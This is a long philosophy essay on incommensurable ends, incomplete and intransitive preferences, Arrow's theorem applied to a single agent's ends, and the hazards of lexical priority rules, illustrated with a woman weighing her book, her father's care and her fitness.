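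Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward" their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues instead that Aristotle's phrase covers both the means to an end and the parts of what achieving it consists in. A cloak is a means to keeping warm, and you know what being warm is before you look for a cloak. But playing in a quartet might be part of a musical life, and working out the parts of such a life is working out what the end is. Wiggins thinks Aristotle treated this as an intellectual problem that takes practical wisdom to solve.

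Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of how people can reason about conflicts. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that it often helps to specify an end more concretely before acting on it. Suppose the student decides that his aim is to help drive out the occupiers, and that he could do this by carrying messages in his own town. He can then do that and look after his mother without deciding which matters more. Richardson judges a specification by its coherence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as finding or making connections between one's ends, so that they support each other, and removing conflicts. He applies the method even to ends that people value only for their own sake.

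A critic could say that specification is too easy, since the student could also remove the conflict by deciding that looking after his mother means writing to her every week. Richardson can answer that this fits badly with his other reasons for wanting to look after her, such as her being alone. That seems right, but sometimes more than one specification will fit. Tenenbaum's singer had the same freedom when she took up running. So specification can remove some conflicts without a ranking, but some people will still have a conflict after they have specified their ends as well as they can.

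Someone with a single supreme end would also have to do this work. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, defends such an end against Wiggins but accepts that circumstances would always affect how anyone could realise it. For example, someone who cared only about living well would still have to work out what that requires in their present situation.

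Elijah Millgram agrees that people can deliberate without a common measure for their ends, but he thinks good deliberation produces one. People learn from experience what matters and, eventually, how much more important one thing is than another. Ana might find after a year that the afternoons with her father mattered a great deal and that the tenth hour of writing each week added almost nothing.

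The obvious objection is that if Ana learned this, it must have been true all along, so she had a ranking without knowing it. Millgram replies by comparing her to a painter who draws on experience but doesn't copy an existing image. The painter can still make mistakes, and experience can still correct Ana, even though she had no finished ranking to copy. This reply is fair, but it shows only that her later ranking *needn't* have existed before. The evidence against an earlier ranking would be better if a different but equally instructive year would have left her with a different one.

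### Four explanations of a missing preference

Suppose Ana has specified her ends as well as she can and still has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and X+, which is X with an extra hour of writing. Philosophers have offered four main explanations for this.

One explanation is that Ana doesn't know enough. Donald Regan holds that if you describe any two things fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. You may be unable to tell which of two heavy suitcases weighs more, even after adding a sock to one of them, but each still has a definite weight. Likewise, X+ may be better than Y even though Ana can't tell.

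This is more plausible for value than for preference. If there are facts about which life is better, Ana could be ignorant of them. But if her preference is a comparative judgement, or a disposition to make one, it's less clear what she could be ignorant of after understanding and comparing both plans. A defender would have to say that more time or better information would bring out a particular judgement, and that isn't true of everyone who is stuck.

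John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and one more hair doesn't change that. Broome holds one option fixed and lines up versions of the other from worse to better. In Ana's case, we can fix plan Y and add hours of writing to plan X. X is clearly worse than Y at one end and clearly better at the other, with a zone in between. If the zone contains several versions of X, it may be false that they are better than Y and also false that they are worse, in which case Ana has a genuine gap. Or it may be neither true nor false that they are better, as with borderline baldness.

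Broome argues for vagueness using what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. If the zone were a genuine gap, its upper edge would presumably be blurred, so some version of X would be neither clearly inside the zone nor clearly above it. It would be false that Y is better than this version, but not false that this version is better than Y. By the principle, this version would then be better than Y, which puts it above the zone. The same goes for every borderline version, so the edge can't be blurred. Since it would be strange for Ana's gap to end at an exact number of minutes, Broome concludes that there is no gap.

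The argument is neat, but it depends heavily on the principle. Many philosophers have offered counterexamples to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that these weaken Broome's case. Others support the vagueness view because it is simpler. We already know that words like "better" can be vague, so we shouldn't add a special kind of gap if vagueness can explain the same cases. This seems to me the stronger consideration, though it is only a reason to try vagueness first and doesn't prove that vagueness explains everything.

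Ruth Chang argues in *Introduction* that every comparison must be made in some respect. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, so the two fruits can be compared in at least one respect. She also argues that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation distinct from "better", "worse" and "equally good". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity.

Chang's argument for parity starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. It then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. She claims that such a small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. But Mozart isn't better than Michelangelo, or worse, or exactly equal, so they must be related in some other way. This argument resembles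 the paradox of the heap of sand. If "one small step never makes the difference" is unreliable there, we shouldn't rely on it here without further reason.

Finally, perhaps no relation holds at all. Boot defends this view in *Problems of Incommensurability* with a medical example. A hospital has 1,000 patients with a disease, 500 of them with a serious form, and its budget covers only 500 treatments. Treating a serious case adds one year of healthy life, while treating a milder case adds two. So the hospital can treat the patients in greater need and add 500 healthy years, or treat the others and add 1,000. Boot thinks that if neither need nor benefit is definitely more important, and the differences in both are significant, then neither policy is better and the two aren't even roughly equal. He warns that talk of rough equality hides the fact that the hospital can't give the patients it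 doesn't treat a complete and impartial justification.

| Explanation | How X+ compares with Y | What might settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Better, worse or equal, but Ana can't tell which | Finding out more |
| Vagueness | Neither definitely better nor definitely worse | Making "better" more precise |
| Parity | Still on a par | Committing to one plan |
| No relation | Still unrelated | Choosing without a comparison |

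All four lead us to expect the same answer from Ana about X+, so small improvements can't help us decide between them, but large ones might. Tenenbaum notes that in some central cases an option can improve a great deal without becoming better than its rival. This is harder to explain if the original options were roughly equal. Someone who appeals to ignorance or vagueness can explain it more easily by saying that the range of uncertainty is wide, but the wider the range, the less useful the supposed ranking is to the person choosing.

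### Creating a reason

Most people who think two careers are equally acceptable keep deliberating, often anxiously, rather than toss a coin. Chang takes this as a clue that deliberation does something besides discovering reasons.

Chang thinks we receive some of our reasons and create others. The given reasons might rule out a career as a contract killer for anyone, and a career in neurosurgery for someone with clumsy hands. If they leave law and music on a par for you, you can commit yourself to music and so give yourself a reason to pursue it. You will then have more reason to be a musician than a lawyer if the choice comes up again. If you don't commit, you can still choose, but Chang says you are merely drifting.

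In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson compares given reasons to the fences of a playground. They limit which reasons we can create, so you can't create a reason to commit murder. But Elson doubts that anyone can create reasons just by willing them, even within those limits. If you promise somebody £10, you have a new reason to pay because your promise is a new fact about the world. Chang's commitments are supposed to create reasons without any such fact.

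Elson also doubts that people must be creating reasons when they keep deliberating. Before a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, kept searching, and then bought that first policy. He created no reasons by searching further, but he gained confidence in his choice and some reassurance, which can be worth an hour's trouble when a mistake would be expensive. He thinks people who keep deliberating between incommensurable options may do so for similar reasons.

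If Elson is right, we can't infer from people's anxiety either that they are creating reasons or that they have a hidden ranking, since they may be looking for a ranking that doesn't exist.

### Why the choice is hard when either option is allowed

Tenenbaum thinks that neither Chang nor Elson has explained why choosing between incommensurable options can be hard even when you already know that you may choose either. He means that it can take thought, as deciding whether to file a joint tax return does even though it isn't painful. He sets aside choices that are only painful. If you have to run over a raccoon to save a child, you will feel terrible, but you don't need to think about what to do.

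Mary, a professor, has advised many colleagues about early retirement. Each time, she listened to the details and concluded that neither retiring nor staying was better. Now she faces the same choice, and she doesn't think she is different from her colleagues. So she can be practically certain that either choice is permissible. Yet it would be bizarre for her to retire on that basis without giving it any thought.

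Elson's account explains why Mary may deliberate, but Tenenbaum thinks that she *has* to. Her thinking also doesn't look like a search for reassurance. People who are already fairly sure that one investment is better tend to check their sums and sources, but Mary thinks about her grandchild and her students, just as she would if she had never advised anyone. Tenenbaum uses the same observation against Chang. Mary can't choose which new reasons to create on the basis of her given reasons, because they leave her options on a par, or on the basis of the created reasons, because they don't exist yet. Choosing what to commit to would therefore have to differ from ordinary deliberation, but Mary's thinking seems ordinary.

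His own explanation borrows Kant's idea that acting rationally means making the right choice for the right reasons. Suppose a restaurant serves asparagus soup that is fairly tasty and fairly healthy, raw broccoli that is healthier but not tasty, and a cheese soufflé that is tastier but not healthy. You can sensibly order the soup because you want something both tasty and healthy, but not just because it's tasty, since the soufflé is tastier. So whether the soup is a permissible choice depends on why you choose it. Ana's plan W, the compromise that Levi's rule forbids, is similar. She could choose it because she wants reasonable amounts of both writing and time with her father, but not just for the writing, since X gives her more of that.

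Mary has learned from her colleagues that there is some good way of choosing to retire, but not that *her* way is good. Suppose she retires so that she can live near her family in Minnesota and still have enough money. If she had read the university's emails, she would have known that a new policy allowed her to move to Minnesota and keep working, with the same time for her family and a higher income. Retiring is permissible, but her reason for it favours continuing to work. If she had retired to write a novel, the policy might not have mattered. And because "more time with my family" can mean many things, she can always specify her plans further and discover another problem.

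This fits Sartre's student well. If he goes to England to fight and spends the war in an office, he will have left his mother without getting what he left her for. So he has something to think about even if he is sure either choice is acceptable. The idea is also relevant to Hare's two boxes. If you knew which holiday was in the box without the $50, you could choose that box for the sake of that holiday, but you don't have that reason when you don't know.

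Tenenbaum admits he has no conclusive independent argument for the Kantian condition. In his example, Jeri marries, divorces and changes careers whenever a very reliable planner says so, without knowing why. Something seems wrong with Jeri's life. But we trust doctors and accountants without fully understanding their reasons, so the condition probably doesn't apply to every decision.

A decision theorist might explain Mary's case another way. "Retire" covers many options, such as retiring to write or retiring to move to Minnesota, and her evidence doesn't tell her which of these are any good. Tenenbaum answers that such a list would be unmanageable, so she would have to rely on rules of thumb. He may be right, but she has a similar problem in his own theory, since there are always more ways to specify her ends. Both sides can therefore agree that the choice is hard because she doesn't yet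 know what she would be choosing, which is different from not knowing where it ranks.

### Telling indecision from indifference

Introspection can't settle whether people have gaps, so economists have looked for evidence in choices. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how indecision could leave a different pattern from indifference. Suppose we learn which plans Ana would be willing to take from different menus:

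- From X and Y, she would take either.
- From X and X+, she would take only X+.
- From X, Y and X+, she would take Y or X+.

Adding X+ to her options rules out X but not Y, whereas it would rule out both if X and Y were tied. Her choices therefore break the usual consistency condition. Since she was willing to take X when she could have had Y, the condition requires that X still be acceptable whenever Y is.

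Eliaz and Ok replace this condition with a weaker one. Suppose Z is on a menu and, for each option the agent would take from that menu, there is some menu containing that option from which she would take Z. Then she must be willing to take Z from the original menu too. Ana meets this condition. She would take X when Y is available but never when X+ is, so the condition doesn't require her to be willing to take X from the full menu. An agent who always meets the weaker condition chooses as if she rejected an option only when she preferred another one on the menu, and her preferences may be incomplete.

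This method distinguishes a gap in her preferences from a tie only if her preferences are transitive, because the alternative Raleigh proposes, complete but intransitive preferences, permits exactly the same choices. Applying the method also requires knowing everything she would be willing to take, and an observer normally sees only what she takes.

Experimenters have therefore given people ways to avoid choosing. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure sum. Someone who was indifferent between the two would have no reason to pay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were incomplete to a significant degree. But someone might also pay because she expects to know her preferences better tomorrow, so the people who paid may have had complete preferences that they didn't yet know.

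Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the decision to a random device. If the known odds improve step by step, a person with a complete ranking should be indifferent at no more than one step. A substantial share of people left the choice to chance at more than one step. As in the small improvement argument, this may be because they lack a complete ranking. The rival explanation is that some people like to randomise, perhaps because it hedges against the unknown odds.

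In experiments by Miguel Costa-Gomes and co-authors, some people had to choose from every menu of real goods, while others could pay a little to defer. Those who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. We would expect this if people who are forced to choose have to invent some of their preferences on the spot. But people with complete rankings might also defer when two goods are very close, which is when they would make the most mistakes.

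Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people whether they could rank various gambles, and used their answers to decide which gambles to give them, so people had a reason to answer accurately. About 40% said they couldn't rank some of the gambles, though they said so rarely. They said so about as often when the odds were known as when they weren't, which suggests that the cause was unsettled tastes and not just unsettled beliefs.

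These experiments make it hard to claim that everyone has a complete ranking they can report when asked. They don't show that gaps are common in ordinary life, and most of the gambles involved only money, which gives people fewer ends to balance than Ana has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different study, by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001), that compared choices between different kinds of things. People tended to choose goods that can't properly be traded, such as friendship, over money, and found these choices the easiest. Beattie and Barlas thought people were following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. So there doesn't have to be a gap when options differ greatly in kind, and an easy choice isn't evidence that someone has consulted a ranking.

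No experiment of this kind could rule out the defence that people have an implicit ranking and report it badly. But Ana can't use a ranking as Mill's umpire if she can't reach it by thinking, even when she is paid to be accurate.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Gaps are one problem for the idea of a ranking in the head. Another is that people sometimes give two definite answers that contradict each other. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began to document these preference reversals in the late 1960s. Kim describes a later study in which college students compared job offers that differed only in salary and holidays:

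| | Salary | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 days |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 days |

The students first said whether they preferred Job A or Job B. Later they saw Job A again, next to a job with 5 days of holiday and no salary listed, and filled in the salary that would make the two equally good. A student who writes $40,000 should prefer A to B, because B has the same 5 days of holiday and pays only $36,500. But most students chose B and then filled in a salary above $36,500.

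The student's choice of B implies that ten days of holiday are worth less than $5,000 to her, but her answer of $40,000 implies that they are worth $8,500. No single ranking of the jobs fits both answers. Researchers have found similar reversals in many settings, including real betting, and Kim reports that a willingness to take plainly worse offers doesn't explain them.

A gap in the student's ranking could partly explain the reversal. If she has only a rough idea that ten days are worth between $3,000 and $9,000, both answers fall within her range. But if that were the whole explanation, we would expect reversals in both directions. Most students reversed in the same direction, so the form of the question must have influenced their answers. Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences when they need them. The student might instead have a stable ranking that one of the questions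 distorts, but anyone who claims this should be able to say which question reveals the real ranking.

Preference reversals clearly disappear in one situation, when people lose money by repeatedly trading on their inconsistent answers. This shows that people can form a coherent ranking of the options in front of them when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show that they had one before the trading started.

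Kim concludes that rationality requires coherence only within a decision, and relative to the goal that the person has adopted for it. Decision theorists usually assume that the preferences a person uses in one decision express lasting beliefs and desires, so that coherence in one decision extends to all the person's decisions. This assumption fails if people construct their preferences for each decision.

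The goal determines which of the agent's values are relevant and how they trade off. Suppose a badly trained runner wants to finish a marathon and also values her health. These values don't settle whether finishing with a permanent injury is better than dropping out unharmed. But if her goal is to finish unless doing so would cause lasting damage, she should rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out unharmed, and dropping out unharmed above finishing with a permanent injury. With a different goal, the same values could give a different ranking. This resembles Tenenbaum's end-relative rankings, except that goals in Kim's account can settle conflicts between values as well as rank options by a single value.

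The student with two answers may then be rational each time. She might have been thinking about saving money when she chose Job B, and about travelling when she filled in the salary. This seems too generous, and Kim agrees that something has gone wrong. He faults her strategy for choosing goals, since she has no coherent way of evaluating job offers. He also admits that it may be hard to say what the two goals were. If we can always supply a goal after the fact, we can excuse any reversal, much as an observer can excuse any choice by redescribing the options.

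Moving up a level doesn't give Ana the ranking she lacks, either. If she asks which goal to adopt for the week, she still has to choose between the book and her father. Kim suggests that a goal can sometimes justify itself. Someone committed to being a good son at every level will always conclude that this is the right goal to adopt. Ana could commit herself to being a good daughter in the same way and choose Y, but a commitment to being a writer would justify itself just as well and lead her to choose X.

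## Why ranking the ends does not rank the options

Suppose Ana does rank all her ends, putting her father's care first, the book second and her fitness third. A utility function ranks options, however, and most options serve several ends at once.

### From ends to bundles

In the simplest case, Ana either achieves an end or she doesn't. With three ends, there are eight bundles she might achieve, from none of them to all three, and 28 pairs of bundles to compare. If achieving more ends is better, she prefers each bundle to any smaller one it contains, which settles 19 pairs. Her ranking of the ends settles five more. For example, she prefers her father's care to the book, so she prefers her father's care and fitness together to the book.

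Three of the remaining pairs have an end in common, such as father and book against father and fitness. Ana can settle these if her ranking of two ends doesn't depend on what else she achieves, an assumption called separability. Separability could fail. She might care more about fitness than the book if she is also looking after her father, because she has to lift him out of bed. Even with separability, her ranking doesn't settle one of the 28 pairs, her father's care alone against the book and fitness together, because it doesn't determine whether the two lesser ends outweigh the greater one. She faces much the same question when she chooses between plans X and Y, since Y is better for her father and X is better for both the other ends.

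The number of unranked pairs grows quickly with the number of ends. Ten ends give 1,024 bundles and 523,776 pairs of bundles. We can rank only 58,025 of those pairs, about 11%, on the grounds that one bundle contains the other. If we add a complete ranking of the ten ends and assume separability, we can rank 351,692 pairs in total. The remaining 172,084, about a third, are still unranked.

More than one complete ranking of bundles can fit the same ranking of ends. Social choice theorists call rankings of bundles that meet these assumptions completely separable preferences, according to *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019). Maclagan counts those without ties in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*. For a given ranking of three ends, there are two such rankings of bundles. There are 14 for four ends, 546 for five, 169,444 for six and 560,043,206 for seven. So two people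 could rank the same seven ends in the same order and still disagree about many choices.

It might seem that Ana could always complete her ranking by giving each end some points and adding them up. That would give her one, but some complete rankings don't come from points at all. Suppose she also wants to keep up her garden and sing in a choir, and ranks these fourth and fifth. In an example adapted from Maclagan, she has these preferences:

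| Ana prefers | To |
|---|---|
| Choir and garden | Book |
| Choir and book | Garden and fitness |
| Garden and book | Choir and father |
| Fitness and father | Choir, garden and book |

Each end appears equally often in the two columns, so the columns must have the same total number of points. But the left side would need more points in every row, so no assignment of points fits all four preferences. Maclagan shows that these four preferences can belong to a complete and separable ranking of all 32 bundles. A utility function can represent that ranking, but not by adding up a fixed value for each end. Of the 546 rankings for five ends, 30 are like this.

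### Letting the ends vote

Ana's real plans serve her ends to different degrees, which makes her ranking of the ends even less useful. Compared with X, plan Z gives her five more hours with her father and two more of exercise, but 15 fewer of writing. She can put her father's care above the book without knowing whether those five hours are worth the 15. (She would know if she gave her father's care lexical priority, so that any gain for him outweighed any loss elsewhere.)

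Ana could instead choose whichever plan is better for more of her ends. This produces her earlier cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Her rankings of the plans by each of her three ends have the same pattern as the votes in a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, where each of three voters has a consistent ranking but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ana ends up with Z if she compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, but she ends up with X if she starts with Y and Z.

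Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine comparing options on twelve equally important dimensions. With twelve options, ranking one above another when it is better on eleven dimensions can still lead to a cycle, even though the rule seems reasonable.

Ranking the dimensions does not always produce a ranking of the options either. In an example that Bar-Hillel and Margalit take from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer cares more about job candidates' intelligence than about their experience. He knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so when two scores are within three points of each other, he goes by experience. Candidate A has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, B has 117 and three years, and C has 120 and no experience. The employer prefers A to B and B to C, but he prefers C to A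 because their scores differ by five points.

### May's marriage partners

Kenneth May looked for majority cycles in an experiment with 62 college students, who compared three hypothetical marriage partners two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

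Seventeen students preferred partner A to B, B to C, and C to A, and nobody had the reverse cycle. In each of these choices, the preferred partner is better on two of the three attributes, so May thought the 17 students were choosing whichever partner was better on most attributes. The other 45 students ranked the partners without a cycle, and 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent.

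May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an informal experiment with hypothetical choices, in which nearly three quarters of the students had no preference cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people can trade one attribute off against another, and are more inclined to do so when they realise they are in a cycle they want to escape.

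The direction of the cycles is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a student picks one attribute at random for each comparison and chooses the partner who is better on it. The partner who is better on two attributes then wins two times out of three, so the chance of the cycle May observed is 8/27, compared with 1/27 for the reverse. Among 62 such students, we would expect about 18 cycles in May's direction and two in the other, which is close to his result. So some of the 17 may have changed their minds between comparisons about which attribute mattered, although random choice doesn't explain why so many students ranked the partners by intelligence.

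Researchers disagree about how often people's preferences really form cycles, because mistakes and changes of mind can produce similar data. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed pairs of lotteries that they thought might produce cycles. Even after considering these other explanations, they found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. This makes it hard to deny that cycles ever occur, but results from specially designed lotteries don't show how common cycles are in choices like Ana's.

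### Arrow's theorem for one person

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad way for Ana to combine her ends. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of a certain general kind has some serious fault. He was thinking about how a society could combine its members' rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that the same mathematics applies if we replace the people with one person's criteria. Ana would be looking for a method that takes her end-relative rankings and turns them into an overall ranking. Arrow's conditions then become:

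| Condition | What it requires of Ana's method |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It works whatever the end-relative rankings are |
| Ordering | The overall ranking is always complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto | A plan that is better than another for every end ranks higher overall |
| Non-dictatorship | No end always gets its way when it favours one plan over another |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two plans keep their overall order if they keep their order relative to each end |

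If there are at least three plans, no method satisfies all five conditions.

Ana's plans illustrate the main step in a proof. Suppose the book and fitness together are enough to rank X above Y, although Y is better for her father. Z must be ranked too. If Z is below X, the book alone has determined their order, because Z is better than X for both other ends. If Z is level with X or higher, it is above Y, and fitness alone has determined the order of Y and Z, because Y is better than Z for both other ends. So if two ends can together determine the order of a pair of plans, one of them can determine the order of some pair alone. The other conditions imply that this end determines the order of every pair, which makes it a dictator. The full proof starts with all the ends, which must determine the order when they agree, and shrinks the group in this way until only one is left.

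Weak Pareto is plausible for a single mind, as long as the list of ends includes everything Ana cares about. Defenders and critics of completeness disagree about the ordering condition. We could weaken it by letting indifference be intransitive, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that each end in some group would then have a veto. Ana would prefer one plan to another whenever it served every end in the group better, and never when it served any of them worse. If all three of her ends had vetoes, she would have the complete but intransitive preferences that Raleigh described, so she would still have no ranking.

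Unrestricted domain is harder to justify for ends than for voters. A voting system has to handle whatever preferences the voters turn out to have, but Susan Hurley argues that a moral value can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way. The same seems true of Ana's ends, since X will always be better for the book than Y.

Some restrictions on the rankings prevent majority cycles. Suppose Ana is deciding only how many evenings to stay at home. Five would be best for the book, three for her father and one for her fitness, and each end does worse the further she moves from its best number. A theorem by the economist Duncan Black implies that majority voting then gives a ranking, with three evenings at the top. But Ana's three plans don't lie along a single line.

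Some versions of Arrow's theorem need only one set of rankings, so they avoid Hurley's objection. They require Ana to treat two choices alike whenever the same ends favour the same side in both. She would have to reach the same verdict whether Y gave her nine more hours with her father than X or nine more minutes. A person who can tell the difference between those cases has no reason to accept this requirement.

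Independence is more attractive. Suppose Ana uses the Borda count, which gives a plan three points for each end it serves best, two for each second place and one for each third. X, Y and Z tie with six points each. Now add plan V, with 19 hours of writing, two with her father and three of exercise, which is worse than X in every way. If first place is now worth four points, X gets 9, Z gets 8, Y gets 7 and V gets 6. Adding a plan she would never choose has broken the tie in X's favor. In elections, independence also makes it harder for voters to gain by misreporting their preferences, but that advantage doesn't apply here because Ana's ends aren't voters. Yet independence also prevents her from using the other plans as clues to how far apart X and Y are, and Arrow's framework gives her no other clues because it includes only rankings.

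### Comparing gains across ends

Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to add a magnitude in one person's mind to a magnitude in another's. Ana's ends all belong to one person, so this reason doesn't apply to her.

Ana also has to compare gains across her ends. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each gain on its own scale doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare the measures with one another. Ana may know that going from Y to X adds twice as much writing as going from Z to Y, and know similar things about her other ends. She still has to decide whether ten more hours of writing and three more of exercise make up for nine fewer with her father. If she can answer every such question consistently, she can build a complete ranking from her ends without a dictator.

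This seems to me the best reply to the theorem, but it doesn't show that Ana has a complete ranking, because it assumes she can make the comparisons that critics of completeness say she may be unable to make. She would need to compare gains at every level, since a tenth hour of writing may be worth less to her than the first. If she can compare these gains only roughly, she gets a partial ranking like the one her two utility functions gave.

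Grades would require less of her. Suppose she rates the plans like this:

| | Book | Father | Fitness | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Excellent | Poor | Good | Good |
| Plan Y | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable |
| Plan Z | Poor | Good | Excellent | Good |

If she goes by the middle grade, X and Z tie for first place and Y comes last. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that methods based on grades can escape Arrow's theorem without measuring the size of any gain. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But for these methods to escape the theorem, "good" has to mean the same for every end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a close relative of the theorem applies if the standards for different ends might vary widely.

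Tenenbaum already grades options within each end, but he could reasonably deny that an excellent week for Ana's book and an excellent week for her father are on the same level. The middle grade is also a crude guide. X would still be "good" overall if it left Ana no time with her father, and X+ would tie with X rather than beat it if both were "excellent" for the book. So grades can give Ana a complete ranking, but it may not fit her preferences.

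### Ranking the options directly

A decision theorist can avoid the problem by starting with preferences over options. Arrow's theorem is about combining several rankings into one, so it doesn't apply to someone who never combines them. Ana could consider each week as a whole and ask how much she would pay for it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that valuing each option separately guarantees transitivity, because prices are ordered. If she can price every week, her ranking is also complete.

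She only has to know how much each whole week is worth, not how much an hour of writing is worth. That is still demanding, because she has to price every possible week, and if she prices X at $500 and Y at $510, she may have no reason for the difference. Preference reversals also show that people's prices can disagree with their choices. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that when pricing isn't the appropriate method, it can hide a cycle in someone's preferences, just as comparing options attribute by attribute can distort a ranking that someone really has.

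This reply protects standard decision theory from Arrow's theorem, because the theory takes preferences as given. But it doesn't show that anyone's preferences are complete. Tenenbaum can't use it, because he thinks that preferences come from ends, and neither can Mill, who wanted a principle that settles conflicts between ends.

### A dictator among ends

Ana could also accept a dictator, an end that always prevails over her others. Unlike a political dictator, who overrides other people, her father's care would override only her own interest in the book and her fitness, so nobody else would have a complaint. The 21 students who ranked May's partners from most to least intelligent made choices that fit this kind of dictatorship, and those choices were not obviously irrational.

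Arrow's definition doesn't require a dictator to have any influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. He counts as a dictator because he is always in the majority, even though he only follows. Similarly, if one of Ana's three ends always ranked the options the same way as one of the other two, it would be a dictator under majority voting without having any influence. This can't happen with an unrestricted domain, because the dictator's ranking must also prevail when every other end ranks the options the opposite way.

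Letting one end dictate the ranking requires less information than any other reply. Ana needs to know only which end comes first and how the plans rank by that end, plus an order among the other ends for breaking ties. This gives her a complete ranking if the ranking by each end is complete, as Arrow assumed, but Tenenbaum doubts that this is always so. Ana can avoid this problem by counting hours, but she would then have to give up ten hours of writing for one more minute with her father.

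## Rules for conflicts between ends and the actions they commit an agent to

If Ana let her father's care decide everything, she would avoid the impossibility result in Arrow's theorem, but she would also settle conflicts she has never imagined. Critics of complete rankings warn that a priority rule, which fixes in advance which end gives way when two conflict, may commit her to actions she would have rejected if she had considered them. Defenders can reply that everybody's principles have consequences they haven't noticed. The danger is greater with some rules than with others.

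### Putting one end first

Suppose Ana gives her father's care lexical priority, so that any gain for him outweighs every loss elsewhere. (Some proposals for AI systems give shutdown instructions this kind of priority.) She adopts the rule while considering plans X, Y and Z. It selects Y, which gives him 12 hours, and she is happy with that. Then she finds a new plan that gives him 12.1 hours and leaves no time for anything else. The rule requires her to take it, so she loses ten hours of writing and her hour of exercise for six more minutes with her father. She adopted the rule to make sure she looked after him, and never considered whether six minutes were worth a week's work on the book.

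John Rawls, who named lexical priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), was aware of this danger. He used the idea to put basic liberties ahead of economic gains, but he thought it worked only if the higher principle made limited demands that people could fully meet, because otherwise they would never get to the lower ones. Ana could follow his advice by giving her father priority only up to eight hours a week. Plans Y and Z both meet that target, so she can choose Y because it is better for the book. This rule is much better, but it still has odd results. A week with 30 hours of writing and 7.9 hours for her father would rank below a week with eight hours for him and no writing.

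Rawls also discussed people who organise their lives around one dominant end. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, held that we should prefer health to sickness, or wealth to poverty, only as far as it helps us to serve God. Rawls conceded that subordinating everything to one end doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice, but wrote that it "still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". He thought that vagueness often hides how extreme such views are. Serving God can sound like a moderate aim if nobody specifies what it involves, but then it won't settle many conflicts. If Ana's dominant end is to spend as many hours as possible with her father, it settles nearly all of them, but it's much easier to see what is wrong with it.

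### Small chances of helping

Lexical priority is even more demanding when an agent doesn't know what will happen. Many people think no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why this view is hard to represent in decision theory. We could give a death infinite negative utility, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. If one drug had a 20% chance of killing a patient and another had a 1% chance, a doctor would then have no reason to choose the safer one.

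Smith instead gives each outcome two numbers, one for deaths and one for headaches, and compares the second numbers only when the first are equal. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The two drugs then score (−0.2, 0) and (−0.01, 0), so the doctor should choose the second. (Preferences like these violate the continuity axiom, so no single utility function can represent them as maximising expected utility.)

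Suppose your friend has a headache, and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers with a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody on the way. Driving scores (−0.0000001, 0) and leaving your friend in pain scores (0, −1), so you have to stay at home, however many friends have headaches. If Ana puts her father's health above her book in the same way, she will hardly ever write. She could always read another medical journal, with perhaps a one in a million chance of finding something that helps him, and that chance outweighs any amount of writing.

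Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for moral rules without exceptions, such as a ban on killing innocent people. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting the skier. If the rule protects only the innocent, and you don't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose, the problem is how sure you have to be before you may shoot.

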